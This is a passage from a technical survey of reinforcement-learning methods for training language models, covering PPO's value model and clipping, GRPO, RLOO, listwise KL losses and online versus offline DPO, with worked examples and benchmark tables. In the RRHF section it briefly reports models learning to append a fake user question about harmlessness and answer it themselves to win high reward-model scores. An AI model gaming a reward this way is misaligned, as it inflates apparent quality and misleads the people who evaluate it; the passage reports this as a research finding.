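When λ is 1, the predictions in between cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(sₜ). The sound first step gets −0.5 because of a later mistake. This averages out over many responses, since others that begin with the same step will succeed, but any single estimate is noisy. When λ is 0, the first step gets the credit it deserves, but only because the value model was right about it. If the value model is wrong, its error biases the gradient, and sampling more responses doesn't remove that bias. Schulman and colleagues considered this kind of bias worse than noise because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

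The other parameter, γ, discounts later rewards. At 0.99, a reward more than about 100 tokens away has little influence. Lowering γ also reduces noise, but it biases the gradient even if the value model is perfect, whereas lowering λ below 1 does so only when the value model is inaccurate. In language model training γ is usually 1, because the reward comes at the end and any lower value would penalise long answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, found that discounting shortened their model's responses and lowered its final performance.

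Many implementations then rescale the advantages across the batch. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this to be one of the settings important for good results.

### The clipped objective

The policy's gradient steps use the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the old policy sampled it:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

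Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average over tokens of

min( ρₜ · Âₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise sets it to the nearer limit. ε is often 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. At the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with advantages in place of rewards. Clipping can take effect only after the policy has moved away from the version that generated the responses.

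Suppose a token had probability 0.20 when the old policy sampled it, and a few gradient steps have raised this to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5. If the token's advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective is 2.4. Raising the probability further would leave it at 2.4, which means the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2, the two terms are −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum is −3.0, the unclipped term, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability down. The reverse happens if the probability has fallen, for example to 0.12:

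| Change in probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Pushes probability down |
| 0.20 to 0.12 | 0.6 | +2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Pushes probability up |
| 0.20 to 0.12 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

The clip is deliberately asymmetric. A good token that is already 50% more probable has moved far enough for one batch, especially since its advantage is only an estimate from the old policy's responses. But a bad token that has become more probable has moved the wrong way, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the parameters they share. If the clip applied here too, the token would provide no gradient to correct the error, which would last at least until the next batch.

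Clipping stops a token's own gradient from pushing its ratio further, but gradients from other tokens can still carry that ratio past 1.2. Clipping restrains movement within one iteration, while the KL penalty restrains the total drift from the reference model, which could become large over hundreds of small steps.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε set to 0.2. Without clipping or a penalty, it averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy, because of a very low score on one task. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty between the old and new policies gave an average of 0.74 at best.

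### What the value model could add

An accurate value model would have two advantages over a ranking loss. The first is that it can assign credit to individual tokens. DPO and RRHF give every token in a response the same weight, so if the four-step answer above is ranked below a correct one, training lowers the probability of its correct first step as well as the mistake. These updates cancel for any identical opening tokens, but separately sampled answers soon diverge. PPO can locate the mistake from the wrong answer alone, because the predicted reward drops there.

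PPO can also learn from one response per prompt, whereas a ranking loss needs at least two with different rewards. PPO compares the reward with a prediction. If the predicted success rate on a problem is 0.3 and λ is 1, a single correct answer gives an advantage of 0.7 at the first token. The same number of samples can therefore cover many more prompts. *S3AC* (2026) cites two recent systems that train large models this way.

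Using more prompts per batch doesn't guarantee a better result. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a heavily modified PPO for mathematical reasoning. A model trained with it scored 60% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard US school competition, when each batch contained 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, but 55% when each batch contained one response to each of many more prompts.

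### Predicting a reward that arrives only at the end

The value model should predict the average final reward from each point in a response, but each response has only one outcome. When λ is 1, that outcome is the training target at every token. In the example, all four targets are 0, including the one before the first step, where the true chance of success may be one half. The value model can learn these averages only from many responses that pass through similar states.

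Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, point out a consequence of using one target R for all T tokens. The squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) · Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response. The second part is the variance of the predictions, so the loss penalises any change within a response. In the example, predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.158. A constant prediction of 0.325 has a loss of only 0.106, although it doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Averaged over all possible responses, the loss is still lowest when each prediction equals the true chance of success. The penalty should therefore matter mainly because training includes so few responses that pass through any particular state. According to Li and colleagues, a second cause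 is that neighbouring states differ by a single token and produce nearly the same gradient, which tends to pull their predictions together.

To check what a value model had learned, researchers took 64 responses to maths problems and stopped each at 19 intermediate points. The policy wrote between 128 and 256 continuations from each point, and the share that succeeded gave a good estimate of the true value. This share often jumped from one point to the next, while the value model's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. *VinePPO* (2024) reports a similar weakness: value networks were barely better than a random baseline at comparing alternative steps. Its method instead estimates values by sampling continuations during training, and it beat PPO on two sets of maths problems in as little as a third of the computing time. But the extra sampling takes more computation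 as responses get longer.

Following earlier work, teams often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value model's predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, and each rise counts as a positive δ. Yuan and colleagues found that early tokens received inflated advantages because their advantages add up the most of these rises. Their policy's responses became much shorter, and its reasoning got worse.

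The final reward should correct this error, but the other habit, setting λ to 0.95, weakens the reward's effect on earlier tokens. At a token 100 places before the end, the last δ has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The value model's targets also become less reliable, because with λ below 1 they depend heavily on its predictions at later tokens.

### Whether it helps in long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues' VC-PPO changes both practices. It first trains the value model on responses from a frozen policy, then uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. *VAPO* builds on this and sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 · l), where l is the response length in tokens, so λ rises from 0.98 at 1,000 tokens to 0.998 at 10,000. Li and colleagues instead train the value model at only three or four widely spaced points in each response. The table compares these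 fixes with plain PPO and with methods that have no value model, mostly versions of GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage.

| Source | Test | Plain PPO | No value model | PPO with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 32B model | AIME, 8,000-token context | 5.6% | 35.8% | 41.9% |
| *VAPO*, 32B model | AIME 2024 | 5% | 50% | 60% |
| Hu and colleagues, 32B model | AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 47.0% | not tested |
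| Li and colleagues, 4B model | Average of seven maths tests | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 8B model | Average of seven maths tests | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

The failures of plain PPO in the first two rows come largely from the value model. *VAPO* scored 11% without the value model's initial training and 33% without the separate λ values. *VAPO* leads DAPO, the method without a value model in that row, by ten points, but it also adds an SFT loss on correct answers. Removing that loss lowers its score to 54%, so perhaps four points of the lead are due to the value model. With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO beat GRPO by ten points on AIME but was level with it on science questions and programming.

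Hu and colleagues got good results from plain PPO by avoiding both habits. Their value model began as a copy of the pretrained language model with a randomly initialized output layer, and they set λ to 1 throughout. For each batch, they updated the value model 12 times but the policy only once, so clipping had almost no effect. Their comparison figure comes from DeepSeek's own training run on different data, so the 1.1-point lead is weak evidence about whether the value model helped.

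Hu and colleagues also disagree with Yuan and colleagues about λ. They found λ = 1 more stable than 0.95, while Yuan and colleagues' VC-PPO scored 41.9% with the policy's λ at 0.99 and only 29.4% at 1. Batch size may be part of the reason, since Hu and colleagues averaged over 8,192 responses for each policy step, which removes much of the noise that a lower λ is meant to reduce.

Li and colleagues' gains are large for such a small change, but their explanation is incomplete. Training the value model at three random points should also shrink the variance penalty and avoid most neighbouring tokens, yet it scored 36.6% on the 4B model, slightly below plain PPO. Covering the whole response at regular intervals also seems to matter. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopts VC-PPO's initial training and λ = 1 targets, finds they are not enough to learn good values, and proposes generative value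 models instead.

The most careful comparison so far, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and varied the number of responses per update. The objective dropped tokens with extreme ratios instead of using PPO's clip. In mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. On long terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

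They explain this by the trade-off between noise and bias that λ controls. A larger batch averages away noise but not the value model's bias, so PPO's lead shrinks as the batch grows. On longer and more complex tasks, the gradient is noisier, so it takes a larger batch to shrink the lead. The earlier results fit this explanation reasonably well. *VAPO* used 512 responses per policy step and outperformed the method it was compared with, while Hu and colleagues used 8,192 and roughly matched theirs.

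Using fewer samples can save more compute than a value model adds. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. However, Wei and colleagues gave their value models information that the policy didn't have, including reference answers in mathematics and the grading tests in the terminal tasks. An ordinary value model has to score a half-finished solution without the answer, so PPO's lead over GRPO at small batches may well be smaller with one.

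## Group-based reinforcement learning and its link to ranking losses

Group-based reinforcement learning replaces PPO's value model with comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Ranking losses also use such comparisons, and in some cases a group-based method and a ranking loss produce identical first updates.

### GRPO and RLOO

GRPO keeps PPO's cycle of sampling, scoring and clipped updates but computes advantages differently. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, write the advantage of response i as

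Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group of responses to one prompt. Some variants leave out the division by σ, the best known being Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a slightly different baseline, the average reward of the other responses in the group. The group mean includes the response's own reward, so a good response raises its own baseline. Leaving that reward out keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the difference is only a constant factor. For a group of G responses, subtracting the full mean gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, which a change in the learning rate offsets.

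The four responses from the earlier example have a mean reward of 0.625:

| Response | Reward | RRHF's push | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +2 | +1.375 | +1.27 | +1.83 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +1 | −0.125 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −1.625 | −1.50 | −2.17 |

RRHF and the group methods treat responses 2 and 3 differently because the group advantages depend only on the rewards, not on the model's scores. The advantages don't need to include the scores because sampling already accounts for them. A response that the policy scores too highly appears in more groups, so training pushes it down more often.

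A centred advantage is also a sum over pairs, because

rᵢ − μ = (1/G) · Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

RLOO's update pushes the better response in each pair up and the worse one down in proportion to the gap between their rewards, whereas DPO's first step weights every pair equally. If the rewards were evenly spaced, say 3, 2, 1 and 0, the centred advantages would be +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the same as DPO's pushes apart from the factor β. DPO and RLOO would then make the same first update, up to a constant, if DPO's reference model were the policy that generated the responses.

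RLOO also drops more of PPO than GRPO does. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) brought it to training on human preferences in *Back to Basics*. They treat the whole response as a single action and use no clipping. They argue that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start from random behaviour, whereas a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are less noisy. When they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue with PPO, the reward was highest with λ at 1 and fell each time they lowered it. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Plain REINFORCE, the policy gradient with a simple baseline, beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%. These were preference tasks with a learned reward model, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning, where some of PPO's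 components do seem to help.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO and RLOO differ in practice mainly in whether they clip and where they apply the KL penalty. RLOO subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Many teams that train reasoning models omit the penalty.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by σ makes the advantages independent of the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the example would double the centred advantages but leave GRPO's unchanged. GRPO therefore uses more of the reward information than an order-only ranking loss but less than a plain policy gradient, since it keeps the relative sizes of the reward gaps within a group but discards their absolute size.

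Dividing by the standard deviation brings back a weakness of order-only losses, which ignore the size of the gaps between rewards. The two lists from the LiPO example, one with widely spread values and one with nearly equal values, both get GRPO advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Without the division, the second list's advantages would be 1/49 the size of the first's.

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the division mainly changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick show that if k of the G responses are correct, GRPO's update on fresh samples is

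σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and incorrect responses, respectively. The factor σ is 0.5 when four of eight responses are correct and 0.33 when only one is. Without the division, the factor is σ², or 0.25 and 0.11. The division therefore raises the weight of a prompt that the policy solves once in eight attempts from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt.

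Dr. GRPO removes the division because its developers considered the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a bias. Bay and Yearick estimated from the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that the division raised these prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. It isn't clear that this does harm, since in their simulation of 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

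### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers

The same formula shows that GRPO with a yes-or-no reward is a contrastive method, because it raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the weight on each. If the old policy succeeds with probability p, a correct response has weight √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one has weight √(p/(1 − p)). At a success rate of 10%, these weights are 3 and 0.33, so training strongly reinforces the rare successes. At 90%, the weights swap, so training strongly penalizes the rare failures.

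*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) rewrites GRPO's clipped objective as a sum over every pair of one correct and one incorrect response. A group with three correct and five incorrect responses has 15 such pairs, the same ones that RRHF's ranking term would compare. RRHF ignores a pair once the policy scores the better response at least as high as the worse one, while GRPO gives every pair the same weight however well the policy already orders it. GRPO stops adjusting a response's probability only when that response's probability ratio reaches the clipping limit.

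Mroueh also asks where repeated GRPO training ends up if a KL penalty ties it to a fixed reference model. If each round finds the best policy for its objective, without clipping, the success rate follows

pₙ = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp( −1 / (β · √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁))) ) )

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and β is 1. The success rate is 75% after the first round and then settles at about 68%. With the raw 0/1 reward and the same β, the best policy would succeed only 40% of the time. Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ, so the division also weakens the KL penalty. Mroueh proves that the final success rate is always above the reference model's, though real training takes a few gradient steps per round and reaches the best policy only approximately.

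### Whether two responses are enough

If GRPO works by contrasting correct and incorrect responses, it should need only one of each. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It Takes Two* by cutting the group to two responses. If the two rewards differ, the correct response gets an advantage of +1 and the incorrect one −1; otherwise both get 0. This is very close to DPO with freshly sampled pairs labelled by a verifier. The two-response version kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16 responses, while using 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time.

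This is surprising on the usual view of GRPO, because the average of two rewards is a very poor estimate of the policy's success rate. Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO's benefit doesn't come from accurate baselines. Both responses come from the same model and answer the same prompt, so their gradients are similar, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the shared noise. If the two gradients had a correlation of 0.8, subtracting with the best possible weighting would reduce the variance to 36% of its original value.

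They also argue that a smaller group only makes the gradient noisier, which is true without division by the standard deviation. In standard GRPO, their own analysis shows that group size also changes what the gradient estimates. The average advantage of a correct response is 1 − p with two responses and (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) with a very large group. Two-response GRPO therefore behaves on average like Dr. GRPO, without the extra weight on hard and easy prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the large-group gradient takes 11 responses for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 69 for one that it solves 5% of the time.

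Hard problems are the main difficulty for small groups. At a success rate of 5%, a pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer only 9.5% of the time, while a group of 16 contains at least one of each 56% of the time. Little is lost if the saved samples go to other prompts of the same difficulty, because eight pairs have a 55% chance of including at least one with both a correct and an incorrect answer. But a team with few prompts will revisit each hard one many times without the model learning anything.

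Other experiments suggest that the best group size depends on whether training data or computation is limited. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search tool, cutting the group size from five to three lowered performance by 0.9 points because more groups had only correct or only incorrect answers. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. For a given number of unique training samples, models trained with groups of 32 improved the most. For a given amount of computation, small groups did better when that amount was low and large groups did better when it was high. Wu and colleagues' result fits this pattern, because they cut most of the computation and lost a little performance.

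### The group gradient as a step towards a listwise target

The link to ranking losses also holds for whole lists and for rewards of any size. Qu and colleagues give each sampled response a score equal to the change in its log-probability since sampling:

sᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x) − log π_old(yᵢ | x)

This is DPO's implicit reward with β at 1 and the sampling policy as the reference model, except that Qu and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens, as GRPO does. A softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

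Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

At sampling, the policy has not yet changed, so every score is zero and each of the four responses has a share of 0.25, regardless of its probability under the policy.

The advantages define a second set of shares, which serve as the target:

wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ)

The centred advantages in the example give targets of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The distance from P to w, measured as the reverse KL divergence, is KL(P ‖ w) = Σ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ/wᵢ). Its derivative with respect to the score of response i is

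Pᵢ · ( log(Pᵢ/wᵢ) − KL(P ‖ w) )

At the moment of sampling, every Pᵢ is 1/G, so log(Pᵢ/wᵢ) equals −Aᵢ plus a constant shared by all responses. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, which equals the constant because the advantages average zero. Subtracting the constant from each logarithm leaves −Aᵢ, so the derivative is −Aᵢ/G. Gradient descent therefore raises log π(yᵢ | x) with weight Aᵢ/G, which is exactly the group policy gradient.

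Every group method of this kind therefore takes its first step towards a softmax of the rewards. The methods differ in the temperature τ that divides the rewards before the softmax. Dr. GRPO uses a temperature of 1, and RLOO uses one close to 1. GRPO uses σ, which changes the targets in the example only slightly, to 0.58, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.04. MaxRL, a newer variant, uses the group's mean reward, which gives hard prompts very sharp targets.

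Qu and colleagues tested the equivalence on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. With only one update per batch, GRPO and explicit reverse-KL training had practically indistinguishable training curves.

### Training on the listwise loss directly

Once the target is explicit, training can use other measures of distance. Qu and colleagues' most successful choice was the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of P and w. Apart from a constant, it is

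L = −Σ wᵢ · log Pᵢ

This is a true listwise loss because it depends on all the scores together and is lowest when every share equals its target. At that minimum, the difference between two scores equals the difference between their rewards, divided by τ. In the example with τ at 1, response 1's score is then 1 higher than response 2's and 3 higher than response 4's. BRIO also sets margins between scores, but they grow with the difference in rank rather than in reward. With DPO, if one response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows.

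The push on each response is wᵢ − Pᵢ, which differs from the policy gradient even at the first step:

| Response | Share at sampling | Target share | Policy gradient (reverse KL) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The policy gradient pushes the worst response down most strongly, while the forward KL version pushes the best response up most strongly. Forward KL lowers the probability of response 2, as RRHF did, but it does so because the response's target share is slightly less than a quarter. At a temperature of 2, the target would be 0.26 and the probability would rise.

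With one correct and one incorrect response, the forward version becomes DPO's loss with a soft label. At a temperature of 1, the loss trains the policy as if the correct response won 73% of comparisons. As the temperature approaches zero, that share rises to 100% and the loss becomes the usual DPO loss.

Qu and colleagues compared both versions with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, matching the temperature in each comparison. They used eight responses per prompt, two updates per batch and no KL penalty towards a reference model. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

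| Model | Temperature as in | Policy gradient | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | GRPO | 32.5% | 35.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Dr. GRPO | 32.2% | 32.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MaxRL | 32.4% | 33.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | GRPO | 47.6% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Dr. GRPO | 49.1% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | MaxRL | 48.6% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

Forward KL won all six comparisons, by about two points on average. Reverse KL gained about one point on average and lost once. The theory would predict this smaller gain, because reverse KL differs from the policy gradient only at the second update on each batch. On a 14-billion-parameter model with a larger dataset, forward KL took 70 steps to match the best result GRPO reached in 200.

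The forward version also kept the policy's answers more varied. It was more likely than the policy gradient to succeed at least once in several attempts in all 15 combinations of task, model and temperature, with tasks including programming and geometry. The reverse version was more likely to do so in 11. Forward KL probably preserves variety because it heavily penalises a policy for giving almost no share to a response with a sizeable target share, so the policy can keep several different correct solutions. In the final tests, however, Dr. GRPO's 8-billion-parameter model beat the forward version on this measure by 60.4% to 59.4%.

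In an ablation, Qu and colleagues kept the same targets but replaced log Pᵢ with log π(yᵢ | x), which turns the method into weighted SFT. Performance dropped severely. Weighted SFT raises the probability of every response, including bad ones, and no response has to lose share for another to gain. The useful part of the method is therefore the competition within the list, which GRPO and ranking losses both have and SFT lacks.

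### Deriving both methods from the probability of a ranking

*Follow the Winners* ranks a batch of responses by reward, treats that order as an observed event, and trains the policy to make it more likely, with a KL penalty. The result is the Plackett-Luce loss, which reduces to DPO when there are two responses.

The link to GRPO is derived by assuming that the only observation is which response wins, and that each response's chance of winning is proportional to exp(r). Each response is then weighted by the logarithm of its chance of winning. In the example, the chances are again 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so the weights are −0.50, −1.50, −2.00 and −3.50. Each weight is the centred advantage minus 1.87, so the method differs only in its baseline from GRPO without division by the standard deviation. To get GRPO's baseline, the derivation replaces the logarithm of a sum with an average. This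 gives an upper bound on the original objective, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the objective itself rises, so the connection is looser than the one Qu and colleagues prove.

*Follow the Winners* then returns to a method close to RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best sampled responses. It stores past attempts in a buffer, repeatedly draws a few at random, and trains the policy to imitate the best of them. It needs neither a value model nor several attempts at the same prompt, which is useful when an agent works in a live system that nobody can reset. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it learned about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two of five attempts. On question answering with a search tool, it scored 35.5%, compared with 32.5% for PPO and 33.6% for GRPO, but the PPO and GRPO figures come from an earlier paper.

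### Where the equivalence ends

The policy gradient matches the reverse-KL gradient exactly only for the first update on a batch. Suppose early updates make response 1 20% more likely and leave the others unchanged. Without clipping, the policy gradient's push on response 1 rises from 0.34 to 0.41, because it multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio. The reverse-KL push falls slightly because the response is now closer to its target. Qu and colleagues show that the difference grows in proportion to how far the policy has drifted. GRPO relies on clipping to stop the push, whereas the push from a listwise loss weakens as responses approach their targets.

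Group methods and order-only losses differ from the start when reward gaps are unequal. If response 4 had a reward of −10 instead of −1, RRHF's gradient would not change. The group's mean reward, however, would fall to −1.625, and response 3's centred advantage would rise from −0.125 to +2.125. A single extreme score can therefore cause training to reinforce a mediocre response.

Two small experiments in *Follow the Winners* show that whether the order or the value of rewards is the better signal depends on the noise. In one, the policy chose between an option with an average reward of 10 and a distractor with an average of 0 but highly variable rewards. GRPO kept to the better option as long as the learning rate was lowered as the noise grew. DPO drifted towards choosing at random, because the distractor won almost half the comparisons and DPO ignored the size of the reward differences.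 In the other, a few rewards were enormous, and GRPO failed to find the best option while DPO remained stable.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. The variant DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them, which requires generating more responses. PPO's value model lets it learn even from these groups, so in this respect GRPO is closer to a ranking loss than to PPO.

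When every response in a group gets the same reward, RRHF's SFT term still trains on whichever one counts as the best. This is harmless if all the answers are right, but if all are wrong, the model learns to imitate a wrong answer. *Follow the Winners* reports a similar problem on Sokoban, where training kept the best three of five attempts. In batches with fewer than three successes, failures filled the remaining places, and the policy collapsed after its success rate peaked at around 40%.

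## Where the responses come from and how well they are used

Comparisons of offline DPO with PPO or GRPO change both the loss and the source of the responses, so several researchers have kept the loss the same and changed only the source. In most of these experiments, the source mattered a great deal, often more than the choice of loss.

### RRHF with different training responses

Yuan and colleagues, who developed RRHF, trained Alpaca on several sets of responses to the same dialogue prompts. The dataset supplied two responses per prompt, and the model generated another four. In the second and third rounds, the model from the previous round generated four new ones.

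| Training responses | Average reward of all responses | Average reward of the best per prompt | Trained model's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's two only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Model's own four only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Both | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Both, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Both, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Alpaca's score fell from −1.18 to −1.31 after it trained on the dataset's responses alone. Two other models, which started at −1.89 and −1.46, also ended at −1.31 after the same training, so the final score depended on the responses and not on the starting model.

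Adding the dataset's responses to the model's own lowered the average quality of the training set, yet the trained model improved slightly, from −1.08 to −1.02. The best response per prompt had improved, which suggests the best response matters more than the average one. LLaMA, the weakest starting model, fits the same pattern. Its own samples were so poor that adding them to the dataset's responses barely changed the best reward (−1.27 instead of −1.28), and the trained model did no better than with the dataset alone.

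### Why one round of sampling has a ceiling

In every run that sampled only once, the trained model's average reward came close to the average reward of the best training response for each prompt. This is unsurprising because a model that minimised RRHF's loss perfectly would always write a response as good as the best one listed, and neither the SFT term nor the ranking term trains it to do better.

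The ceiling has been observed but not proven, and one run exceeded it by 0.01. A loss such as DPO, which keeps widening the gap between two responses, could move the policy further beyond its training samples, but no one has scored the responses it would produce there.

Sampling more responses per prompt raises the best reward slowly. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of two responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. Sampling the next round from the trained model instead shifts the whole reward distribution up.

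The gains from resampling shrank from 0.06 in the second round to 0.02 in the third, and the trained model fell further behind its best training responses. Part of this shortfall comes from how Yuan and colleagues measured rewards. Some models learned to add a fake user question asking whether the response was harmless and then answer yes, which the reward model scored highly. Yuan and colleagues removed these additions when testing the models but not when scoring the training responses. When they left the additions in, the models' rewards were again close to the training maximum. The second round still brought some real improvement, since human judges preferred its responses to the first round's in 10% of comparisons and called the rest ties.

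Sampling from the current policy throughout training removes the fixed ceiling, but RRHF then needs a KL penalty.

### The same loss with old and fresh responses

RRHF's rounds differ in the amount of training as well as in the responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using one ranking loss both offline and online. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the two responses instead of widening it without limit. A "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled a dataset of response pairs in place of human judges. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy trained on its own samples, labelled by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same pairs, so both policies depended on the same original judgements.

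On summarisation and three dialogue tasks, the online policy generally had a higher win rate than the offline policy at any given KL divergence from the SFT model, and it reached a higher peak. Tang and colleagues found this even though they tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

They then tested several explanations. One was the wider range of responses that the online policy sees. To test it, they recorded all of the online policy's training data, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. Training on this data in its original order would reproduce the online run exactly. With the data shuffled, the offline policy improved little, except on one of the dialogue tasks. Shuffling the data only lightly did no harm. It therefore seems to matter that the policy trains on responses at roughly the stage when it would write them.

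Better responses didn't close the gap between online and offline training either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the fully trained online policy, which had a very high win rate, but an offline policy trained on them from the SFT model improved only slightly. Offline training benefited from data close to the starting policy's own output, which is what online training uses in its first steps. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss closer to SFT.

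The offline policies, however, were better at ranking responses. When Tang and colleagues used the policies' probabilities to predict which of two responses in the dataset had won, the offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and the online ones less than half the time. In Yuan and colleagues' test, RRHF likewise ranked responses better than PPO. Tang and colleagues found this difference without changing the loss, so RRHF's better ranking may come largely from its fixed training data.

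### From offline to online DPO, and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta asked how often the samples need refreshing and whether DPO with fresh samples can match GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task.

For mathematics, a verifier checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained one randomly chosen correct response and one incorrect one. For open-ended requests, 1,000 prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses. DPO then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The mathematics columns show the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 attempts per problem. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's response to a baseline response, corrected for length.

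| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | too unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | not tested | not tested | not tested | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 |
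| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 |

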